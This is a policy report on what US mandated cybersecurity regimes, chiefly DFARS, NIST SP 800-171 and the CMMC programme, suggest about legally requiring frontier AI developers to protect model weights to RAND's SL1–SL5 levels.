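# Lessons from mandated cybersecurity regimes for securing frontier AI model weights

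## What a mandated security level is, and why it is proposed for AI model weights

A mandated security level is a legal duty on a private company to protect an asset well enough to defeat an attacker of a stated strength. The US government already requires electric utilities, nuclear plant operators and defence contractors to follow various security standards. Some policy researchers now propose a mandated security level for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies would have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

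Security for AI model weights is usually measured on a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit US research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) developed the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* with help from some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. A company at SL1 can keep out amateurs, while one at SL5 could plausibly keep out the most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority for them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that cites two people familiar with the matter and places both companies at or just below SL3. Security at that level can keep out criminal gangs but not intelligence services.

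### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model is expensive. Nevo and colleagues cite reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights are the numbers that result from the developer's chips, data and algorithmic refinements, so a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so by a 2024 estimate. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can neither monitor nor restrict what anyone does with the copy.

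A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compared weights with the research know-how behind them. According to the study, stolen weights give a thief a capability that works immediately. Know-how can be worth more in the long run, because it carries over to later generations of models, but only a thief with chips, data and engineers can exploit it.

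Weights are also the easier of the two to guard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep it on a few servers behind interfaces that resist copying. An engineer can take an architectural idea elsewhere just by remembering it. Weights do still leak, though, and nobody can recall the copies. Nevo and colleagues count at least one such leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

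A competitor can gain a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. RAND's scale covers distillation, and its safeguards include a cap on queries per account, but a law that covered only how a company stores its weights would not have addressed those campaigns.

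### Why a developer might spend too little

The case for leaving the security of model weights to the market is that developers have good reason to protect weights that cost them so much, have money and expertise, and in several cases have voluntarily published security frameworks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out this case and then explains why relying on the market may fail.

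The main problem is that much of the harm from a stolen model falls on people other than its developer. If a foreign service steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, the developer loses some business, but the victims of the attacks bear the remaining losses. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend far less on security than the public would want. US rules for chemical plants rested on the same reasoning, since more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites. Competition adds to the problem because security slows development, so a company falls behind if its rivals skimp on security and it does not. A common standard could help, since each company would know that the others bear the same burden.

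The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be, which people disagree about. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear power or the electricity grid, has little history of security lapses that hurt the public. They quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of such threats "preposterously ridiculous". A strict standard could also shut out small firms, or hold back US developers while Chinese rivals face no similar requirement.

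Direct evidence that developers underspend on security is weaker than the theoretical argument. It consists largely of former employees' accounts of lax practice and published frameworks that differ in their thresholds and safeguards. The *Financial Times* report is stronger evidence, because if two of the leading developers are at about SL3, commercial incentives have so far not produced protection against states.

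### Five attackers, five levels

Nevo and colleagues described five kinds of attacker and then defined a security level to match each one. Each attacker has all the means of the weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
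| SL3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has fewer resources but better access) | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

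SL4 is meant to stop operations that the most capable states can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop those they reserve for a handful of targets. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of its kind, while an SL5 system is defined more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

The same researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. Some are mundane, such as exploiting unpatched software or guessing passwords. Others involve bribery, a spy who applies for a job, tampered equipment from a supplier, or an armed break-in. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each attacker against an ordinary technology company. The researchers then assigned safeguards against each vector to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors were feasible only for states, so a company that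 has only dealt with criminals may never have prepared for them. Because an attacker needs only one open route, extra spending on software defences does not make up for a bribed engineer or a forgotten second copy of the weights.

The three upper levels call for different kinds of organisation. SL3 is ordinary corporate security done very thoroughly. The company reduces the number of people with access, lets them reach the weights only through software that hinders copying, runs a programme against insider threats and maintains two independent layers of defence. For this level, RAND's 2024 report also lists requirements from defence contracting, namely NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalogue of safeguards for sensitive but unclassified information, and the top tier of CMMC, the Pentagon's programme for checking contractors' cybersecurity.

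At SL4 the company stops trusting software at critical points and relies on hardware instead, because a state attacker may know of many flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered. For example, the company can physically limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and disruptive. SL4 also requires four independent layers of defence.

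SL5 requires eight, and the company gives up much convenience. Outside production use, the weights sit on a network isolated from the outside world, protected to a standard equivalent to that for Top Secret information. When something breaks, the company puts security ahead of getting the system running again. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Nevo and colleagues suggested that the necessary measures might take about five years.

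The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the defences needed against states. Some believed that the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A mandate aimed at state-level attackers would therefore have to rest on the part of the scale where experts agree least.

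### The level and the list

Each level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition names the attacker that the company should be able to stop. The benchmark is a list of safeguards that RAND's researchers, after consulting experts, estimated to be the minimum needed to stop that attacker. RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own version two years later.

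The warning matters because a company could adopt every safeguard on the SL4 list and still lose its weights by a route that nobody had listed. Nevo and colleagues assume that such routes exist, especially among state services. Another company might fail the list because it uses different safeguards, even if they stop the same attacker. RAND claims only that a benchmark can help show whether a company falls consistently short of what experts would expect at that level.

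A law that required "SL4" would have to specify whether it meant the list of security measures or the attacker they are meant to stop. If it meant the list, an inspector could check each item, but a pass would not establish that the company could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The danger would be paper compliance, in which a company meets the documented requirements without gaining the intended security. If it meant the attacker, somebody would have to show that 100 specialists with a year and $10 million to spend would probably fail, which an inspector could not determine from a document.

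Regulators in other industries have also had to choose between prescriptive and outcome-based standards. A prescriptive standard tells companies which safeguards to have and how to implement them. The payment card industry's rules, for example, require controls on network access, maps of where card data travels and particular tests, though a company may substitute another safeguard if it can show the same effect. This works fairly well because banks, shops and payment processors handle much the same data. An outcome-based standard states the result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. The US chemical-plant programme set 18 such standards, with aims such as deterring theft and controlling access. A university laboratory with dangerous chemicals could lock down one building, whereas a prescriptive rule might have required a fence around an open campus.

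One cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that prescriptive rules can turn security into a "check-the-box" exercise, in which a company completes the steps and assumes it is safe. Outcome-based rules make it easier for a company to do too little, so a regulator must review its plans, and reviewers may disagree about what is adequate. RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL5 are outcome-based, but its benchmarks are closer to prescriptive rules.

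### What a compliance regime needs

A standard has little effect by itself. Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes in industries including chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health care and payment cards, and identified four parts that a regime needs. An institution with legal authority, staff and technical expertise runs the regime. Security requirements set out what companies must do. Verification checks whether they have done it, through audits, automated scans, incident reports or a company's own signed statement. Enforcement imposes consequences for noncompliance, such as fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or public exposure.

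Weakness in any of these can undermine the rest. The office that enforces US health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had just 60, while breaches and complaints rose. In its early years it relied mainly on companies' own assessments, and when it began to audit samples it found widespread non-compliance. In the payment card system, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The chemical-plant programme lost its legal authority in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce it.

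Regulators also punish less than their powers allow. Mitch and colleagues found that in most regimes, regulators seem to reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations and otherwise ask for a plan to fix the problem. That may be sensible when the aim is to get flaws fixed, but it is less reassuring for model weights, where a single theft cannot be undone.

None of this shows which kind of regime makes companies hardest to break into. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on how well the regulated companies resist attack to draw firm conclusions. Much of their evidence concerns compliance rather than resistance to attack. Breach records also miss many attacks by states. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company with no reported breach may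 have good defences, or it may have been breached without noticing.

The public record has at least partial answers to narrower questions about each regime. How many years passed between the decision to impose a standard and the first check with consequences? What did compliance cost, and who paid? Did inspectors examine documents, or test whether the safeguards worked? Who did the regulator punish, and how severely? Which companies were breached while the rules applied to them?

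## Defence contractors grading their own security

US defence contractors had to follow a federal cybersecurity standard before CMMC existed, and they have judged their own compliance for most of the time the standard has applied. The Pentagon designed CMMC to add a requirement for outside assessments but suspended that requirement in July 2026. Self-assessment is again the main check, alongside selected government inspections (law firm Jenner & Block, *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). A new mandate for AI developers could introduce self-assessment sooner than other checks because it needs no trained inspectors.

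### The clause and its 110 requirements

The duty comes from a clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts. The clause covers sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, technical manuals and source code with a military use. The November 2013 version appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *252.204-7012 Safeguarding of unclassified controlled technical information* (2014).

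The current text, DFARS *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the probability and consequences of a loss. That phrase alone would be an outcome-based standard, but the clause also sets a minimum. Contractors had to implement NIST SP 800-171, the government catalogue that RAND lists among its SL3 safeguards, by 31 December 2017. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Contractors must also include the clause in any subcontract that involves the same kind of information.

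The catalogue contains 110 requirements. Some are technical, such as two-factor login, activity logs and scans for known software flaws. Others concern people and buildings, such as screening staff and escorting visitors. Many leave the details to the contractor. For example, a contractor must limit failed login attempts but can choose the limit. The catalogue falls between a prescriptive and an outcome-based standard because it fixes the list of controls but accepts any solution that satisfies a requirement.

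### The submarine theft

The best-known theft from a contractor under this clause became public on 8 June 2018. The Washington Post reported that hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security had taken 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center that January and February. The stolen files included sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems and plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. All of this was on the contractor's unclassified network. The newspaper's sources did not name the company.

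The clause almost certainly applied to it. A Navy official later told government auditors that all contracts had to include the clause, and the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements had passed only weeks before the theft. It is harder to judge whether full compliance would have stopped the hackers, because how they got in is not public. Two-factor login would have hindered an intruder with a stolen password, and prompt patching would have blocked one who relied on a known flaw, but neither offers much protection against a flaw the software's maker has not yet discovered. The catalogue also requires contractors to monitor outbound traffic, which might have revealed hundreds of gigabytes leaving the network.

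Public information about other incidents consists mostly of totals. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports that 126 contractors disclosed 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. That total includes stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as intrusions, and the auditors did not say how many incidents involved foreign states.

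In July 2018 the Pentagon's chief information officer said basic security practices could have prevented the overwhelming majority of incidents. This is a good argument for the 110 requirements as protection against ordinary attacks, but a weaker one for them as protection against intelligence services, which SL3 safeguards are not meant to stop.

### What auditors found in 2019

On the day the Post published its story, the Secretary of Defense asked the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, to audit contractors' security. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 companies with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. They excluded 17 whose contracts had expired or who held no sensitive information on their own systems, and added one company from an earlier audit. One of the remaining ten used government equipment, so the auditors examined security controls at nine. The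 sample was not statistical, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the industry, but the auditors found the same weaknesses at one company after another.

| Weakness | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Automatic locks too weak, after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| Two-factor login not enforced | 7 |
| Strong passwords not enforced | 7 |
| Known software flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
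| Data on USB sticks and discs not protected | 6 |
| Activity reports not produced or reviewed | 3 |
| Staff access not limited to what their jobs require | 3 |
| No scans for software flaws | 2 |
| Physical security missing | 2 |
| Security incidents not tracked | 1 |
| No oversight of an outside firm guarding the network | 1 |

All nine contractors initially fell short on two-factor login, but two corrected this during the audit. At one company, 432 of the 638 software flaws found in a July 2018 scan were still there in September, including 37 critical ones. Another had not installed a fix available since 2011. A third locked idle computers only after an hour because employees had complained about retyping their passwords. Its systems administrator said the data on its portable drives was not "sensitive enough" to require encryption. An amateur or ordinary criminal could exploit these failures.

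Contractors did not always fix the weaknesses that inspections found. Auditors had told one missile defence contractor that it lacked two-factor login, control over portable drives and a process for reviewing system activity. When they returned in November 2018, the company had not fixed the first two problems and had set up activity reports on only 18 of its more than 200 devices.

The Pentagon had done little to find any of this out. It had told contractors in 2017 that the clause did not require the government to monitor them. A lawyer for one Navy command considered a contractor's self-certification sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two contractors complied fully because they had written security plans, but the auditors found weaknesses at both. The auditors replied that a plan describes what a company intends to do and is no evidence that the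 controls exist or work.

Some of the officials' objections were reasonable. Several doubted that their contracts gave them the right to inspect a private network, and others said they lacked the staff. The Pentagon did not know which contractors held sensitive information, so it could not have drawn up a complete list of sites to inspect. A regulator of frontier developers would find it easier to staff inspections and list the sites, because there are few developers and each knows where its weights are. It would still need an explicit legal right to enter and inspect.

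The DoD Inspector General recommended that contracting offices verify compliance before awarding a contract and at least once a year afterwards. It also wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters, as the DoD does on its own systems. The chief information officer's office refused. It treated the federal rules on sensitive unclassified information as a maximum rather than a minimum, arguing that they prohibited stricter demands. The Inspector General disagreed and still lists the password recommendation as open.

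### How a contractor calculates its score

While the audit was under way, the Pentagon began to develop a common way of measuring compliance. The result, its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), reduces the 110 requirements to one score. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could cause.

| Effect of not meeting the requirement | Number of requirements | Points lost for each | Maximum loss |
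|---|---|---|---|
| Could allow significant exploitation of the network or theft of data | 42 | 5 | 210 |
| As above, but with partial credit (two-factor login and government-validated encryption) | 2 | 3 or 5 | 10 |
| Specific and confined effect | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Limited or indirect effect | 51 | 1 | 51 |
| No written security plan | 1 | No score possible | None |
| **Total** | **110** | | **313** |

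A contractor that has a security plan but meets none of the other requirements therefore scores 110 − 313 = −203. One that meets every requirement except controlling USB sticks (5 points), encrypting sensitive data on mobile devices (3 points) and escorting visitors (1 point) scores 101.

Outside the two exceptions in the table, a half-installed control earns no credit, even if the contractor has a plan to finish it. But a requirement still counts as met if a temporary problem arises later, such as an update disabling an approved encryption tool, as long as the contractor is working through a repair plan. It also counts as met if the security plan describes a permanent exception, such as a factory machine that cannot support a control. A contractor can therefore have a perfect score despite known gaps.

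The total also doesn't show which controls are missing. A score of 105 could mean that a company doesn't scan for software flaws, or that it has five minor gaps. The Pentagon's supplier database records the total but not the result for each requirement, so an official comparing two bidders cannot see the difference.

The Pentagon assigns "Low" confidence to a self-assessed score because the contractor produced it. If trained Pentagon staff review the security plan, the result earns "Medium". For "High", they also examine evidence such as scan results and ask for demonstrations, preferably on site. Even these assessors do not need access to the contractor's network, and the procedure does not include a red-team attack. A score with "High" confidence is good evidence that the controls exist, but it does not measure how long they would delay a skilled intruder.

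Under DFARS *252.204-7019 Notice of NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), a company that had to implement NIST SP 800-171 needed an assessment no more than three years old to be considered for a contract. The contracting officer had to check that a current score was on file, but the rule set no minimum score. The Pentagon has since deleted this provision, and contractors now file their self-assessed scores under CMMC, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. The current federal rule, *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR (2026), keeps the same deductions.

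### When a false score becomes fraud

The main legal threat to a contractor that inflates its score is the False Claims Act, a general law against defrauding the government. A contractor breaks this law when it bills the government under a contract that requires certain security controls, knowing that it does not have them, but a wrong score alone is not enough.

The law also pays insiders to report fraud. Someone who knows of the fraud can file a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to join the case. If the case succeeds, the insider receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative (2025), a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

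MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is one example. In its settlement, the company admitted the main facts, which appear in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In January 2021 it filed a score of 104, which implies between two and six unmet requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142, which is possible only if at least 56 of the 110 requirements are unmet.

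MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database for another 11 months. In January 2023 its head of security filed a lawsuit, according to *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The complaint alleged that senior executives had known of a "chronic failure" to comply. The government served a subpoena that March, and the company corrected its score in June. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

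The false score had been on file for almost two and a half years. According to the Justice Department, a paid consultant discovered the error, and the company corrected it only after the government had begun to investigate. An employee whose job provided direct knowledge of the company's security filed the lawsuit. The Department's announcement mentions no theft of data. One strength of the law is that the government can act before a breach or without proving one.

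Three other settlements also began with lawsuits by insiders. Penn State University settled allegations that it had misstated when it would put missing controls in place. Raytheon's case concerned an internal computer system that the company used for Pentagon work without the required safeguards. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had filed a score for a campus-wide system that did not exist. The settlements resolved allegations without establishing liability in court.

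Settlements are rare, however. The Justice Department announced an initiative against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and MORSECORP's settlement was only the ninth under it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Only three of the nine focused on knowing failure to implement NIST SP 800-171. The two largest were for $11 million each. Jenner & Block estimated that more than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed a CMMC assessment. The small number of cases does not show that most scores are honest, because a case usually depends on an employee who knows the score is false and is willing to risk their career to report it.

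If Congress applied the same approach to AI, the law would also leave a gap, because it protects government money and so covers only frontier developers that sell to the government or receive federal funds. A mandate covering all frontier developers would need its own penalty for false statements, and its own protection and reward for employees who expose them.

### Record scores, falling confidence

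In 2026 contractors reported their highest scores yet but were less confident that those scores were accurate. Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors in May for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to defence contractors. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier. The share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification.

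The security company Kiteworks published a survey in the same week in August. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the two surveys as consistent, although its headline describes confidence as rising. The difference may come from what the surveys asked, since a contractor can feel readier for certification while doubting the accuracy of a particular number. Both companies sell products or services to contractors worried about compliance, so they have a commercial interest in finding those worries justified.

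The fall in CyberSheath's figures has at least two plausible explanations. Contractors may have inflated their scores to stay eligible for work, or they may have examined their systems more carefully as outside assessments approached and realised how uncertain their earlier answers were. The timing somewhat supports the second explanation, because Merrill Research surveyed contractors in May, when they still expected the assessments to begin in November. If that explanation is right, the prospect of assessment was making contractors more candid, and the Pentagon removed that prospect two months later.

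Lack of money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Contractors in the CyberSheath survey spent an average of $155,204 a year on compliance, and 77% considered their budgets about right or more than enough. Most did not object to regulation either, since 90% supported a legal minimum standard. Yet a contractor that gave itself the average score of 51 would be missing at least 13 of the 110 requirements, more than eight years after the deadline for meeting them all.

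## CMMC: certification delayed, priced and suspended

CMMC kept the 110 requirements and changed who checks them. Under the full programme, a company that handles sensitive defence information would have had to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract involving it. The Pentagon created the programme in 2020, after the Inspector General's audit. It suspended the outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before they would have become mandatory.

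### Who checks each level

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels based on how sensitive the information in a contract is.

| Level | Information in the contract | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
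| 2, self-assessed | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The company itself, every three years |
| 2, certified | Sensitive information related to defence | 110 | An accredited outside body (C3PAO), every three years |
| 3 | Critical sensitive information | 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A company that assesses itself at Level 2 may leave some requirements unmet at first if it meets them within 180 days, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon).

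C3PAOs are private companies chosen and paid by the contractors they assess. The Cyber AB, a non-profit under contract to the Pentagon, authorises C3PAOs. Each C3PAO must also pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a Pentagon unit that also carries out the Level 3 assessments. The Pentagon therefore planned to use private assessors for most companies and its own staff for the most sensitive cases.

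Only Level 3 adds controls against state-level attackers. Its 24 extra requirements come from NIST SP 800-172, a supplement with 35 enhanced safeguards against "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded intruders who often work for a state. Among other things, a company must search its network for intruders who may already be inside and have specialists test its defences by trying to break in.

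In its October 2024 rule, the Pentagon expected about 1,500 companies, less than 1% of those in the programme, to need Level 3, the top tier of CMMC. Even these companies might not have withstood a foreign intelligence service, since RAND lists Level 3 among its safeguards for SL3, a security level below those meant to stop such attackers.

### Six years of delay

In the defence policy act for 2020, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors. The first version came out in January 2020, with five levels and outside assessments for almost every contractor. Companies objected to its complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the price of the assessments. Many of these objections came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of defence contractors. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler design that had three levels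 and allowed self-assessment where the information was less sensitive.

Turning the new design into law then took almost three years. The Pentagon published a draft rule in December 2023 and the final one in October 2024. That rule created the programme, but contracting officers needed a second rule before they could write CMMC requirements into contracts.

The second rule faced the Trump administration's demand that agencies remove ten regulations for every new one. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quotes a Pentagon official who still had "a hope and a prayer" of finishing the rule by mid-2025. The Pentagon issued it on 10 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 November.

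The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in four phases over three years. The first phase, self-assessments, began in November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026, a third phase in November 2027, and full implementation after that. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended all three remaining phases in July 2026, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).

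The suspension also applied to existing contracts. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from new solicitations, and from signed contracts at the next option period or administrative change, the legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports. Contractors had been hurrying to get assessed before the November deadline, according to DefenseScoop. Those who had already paid for an assessment now held a certificate that Pentagon contracts could no longer require.

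Six and a half years after the first version of CMMC, the Pentagon had not made outside assessment a general condition of its contracts. Frontier developers train several generations of models in that time, so a mandate introduced this slowly would leave many sets of weights without any outside check.

### How much of the cost comes from the assessment

Davies justified the suspension mainly by cost. In the Department of War announcement, she cited reports from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms, and said the requirements created "prohibitive compliance costs". The SBA estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026).

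The Pentagon's own estimates range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. Even the highest is only about a fifth of the SBA's figure. But the Pentagon counted only the cost of being assessed. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors already had a legal duty to meet them. The SBA's total includes much of that security work, since it estimates that a company without an outside assessment would still spend $388,600.

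A third set of figures comes from PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to small defence contractors. The figures separate the assessor's fee from the cost of preparing the documents.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| SBA | Compliance with an outside assessment | $593,800 |
| SBA | Compliance without an outside assessment | $388,600 |
| Difference between the two SBA figures | What outside assessment adds | $205,200 |
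| Pentagon, as reported by GAO | Assessment only, from the cheapest type to the dearest | $4,042 to $117,768 |
| PreVeil | Assessor's fee | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| PreVeil | Documentation | $40,000 to $70,000 |

The SBA's figures put outside assessment at about 35% of the total cost. The suspension spares a small firm that expense, but the firm must still pay the rest to comply with its contract.

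The SBA's $205,200 is also well above the Pentagon's highest estimate. PreVeil's two items total $70,000 to $120,000, which is close to the Pentagon's figure, although PreVeil has an interest in making the usual route look expensive. Preparation may account for some of the remaining gap. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same requirements as the contractors, paid for a practice assessment before its official one.

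The larger part of the money goes to services that a contractor needs to meet the 110 requirements, whether or not anyone inspects it. In its response to the Pentagon's review, The Cyber AB (2026) said that two of its own main costs were an outside firm to run its IT and security and Microsoft's cloud service for government work.

Most of the SBA's $388,600 would therefore be an existing expense for a company that met the 2017 deadline, but a new one for a company that had only claimed to comply. Some of the costs that contractors attribute to CMMC are probably for work they should have done years earlier, which became urgent once an assessor was coming.

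Small firms have a fair complaint about timing. Contractors can build the cost of compliance into their rates, so the government eventually pays for much of it. But under the full programme, a company needed its certificate by the time the Pentagon awarded the contract. A newcomer would have had to spend the money before knowing whether it had won. GAO warned that some small businesses might leave defence work for this reason.

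The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of C3PAOs are small businesses, and that they have largely met the same 110 requirements without being able to charge the cost to a defence contract. But C3PAOs sell cybersecurity expertise, so the comparison makes the programme look less burdensome than it is for a small company that makes machine parts.

Cost would be a weaker objection to assessing frontier developers, because even the highest figure in the table is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. The security work itself would be a larger burden for them than the assessment, partly because SL4 and SL5 slow research.

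### Too few assessors

The other reason for the suspension was a lack of assessors, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months earlier, experts had said the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors rather than around 100, as reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026).

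PreVeil estimates that about 80,000 companies need a certificate, which is lower than Jenner & Block's estimate. Certificates last three years, so even the lower figure means roughly 26,700 assessments a year.

In August 2026 there were just over 110 C3PAOs with just over 1,100 certified assessors. Each C3PAO would have to complete about 240 assessments a year, or nearly five a week. If each assessment took two certified assessors, every assessor would have to work on about 48 a year, or close to one a week.

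About 2,000 contractors obtained certificates between early 2025 and August 2026, or roughly 1,300 a year. That is 5% of the rate needed to certify 80,000 companies every three years.

The plan might still have worked despite this calculation, because the number of assessors was growing quickly. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, so the total rose by about three-quarters in eight months. The number of C3PAOs rose from 92 to more than 110 over the same period. The Pentagon had also spread demand over three years, and the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

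Growth on that scale depends on people believing that the requirement will take effect, because assessors must pay for training and C3PAOs must secure their own systems before either can earn anything from certification. The Cyber AB says they have already waited through three years of rulemaking and warns that they would not survive another long pause.

GAO had seen the danger coming. In March 2026 it compared the Pentagon's plans with seven elements that it expects of any sound strategy. The plans contained six, including goals, milestones and a division of responsibilities, but only partly covered outside factors that could derail the programme. GAO named three such factors:

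- there might be too few private assessors
- small companies might leave defence work because of the cost
- NIST had issued a new edition of the catalogue in May 2024, while CMMC still used the old one

Pentagon officials told GAO they had not analysed these factors because they could not control them. Some said they had not known they were supposed to. The officials planned to waive the assessment requirement for particular contracts if there were too few assessors. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that frequent use could defeat the purpose of the programme. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, but four months later it suspended the assessments because of two of the three factors.

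The Pentagon's own buyers were not ready either. They decide which CMMC level a contract needs, and the programme office wanted about 113,000 of them to complete a voluntary introductory online course within a year of the November 2025 start. By September 2025, seven months after the course opened, 267 had done so.

In January 2025 the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that the department had not made sure that C3PAOs, the companies that check contractors, met every condition for authorisation. The Pentagon needed many more of these companies at the time.

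Because there are so few frontier developers to assess, the assessors' skill would matter more than their number. Few people can judge whether a company could defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, and many of them work for governments or for the developers themselves. Legislators who wanted to rely on private assessors would need to estimate how many people have this skill before setting a deadline.

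### The dispute over outside assessment

Davies has also argued that CMMC measured the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security", she told a conference in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She said an assessment records the state of a network at one moment, whereas attackers adapt continuously. She added that the programme protects data but not the machinery on a contractor's production line, which an attacker could sabotage.

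The Cyber AB defends the programme, but its account of the assessment it had to pass is some of the best evidence for the criticism that CMMC is largely paperwork. It wrote its risk assessments to match the language of the requirements and the keywords assessors looked for, and ran some exercises solely to satisfy the assessors. It was unclear how much detail the documents needed, so staff wrote more than necessary and spent many hours on revisions. The Cyber AB considers much of this work out of proportion to its security value.

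It lists four controls as the most useful: two-factor login, limits on what each user can access, monitored activity logs, and prompt fixes for known software flaws. Auditors found failures in all four areas in 2019. An assessor can test each control directly on a company's systems, without relying on a written policy. A regime that relied more on such tests would address part of the criticism while keeping the outside assessor.

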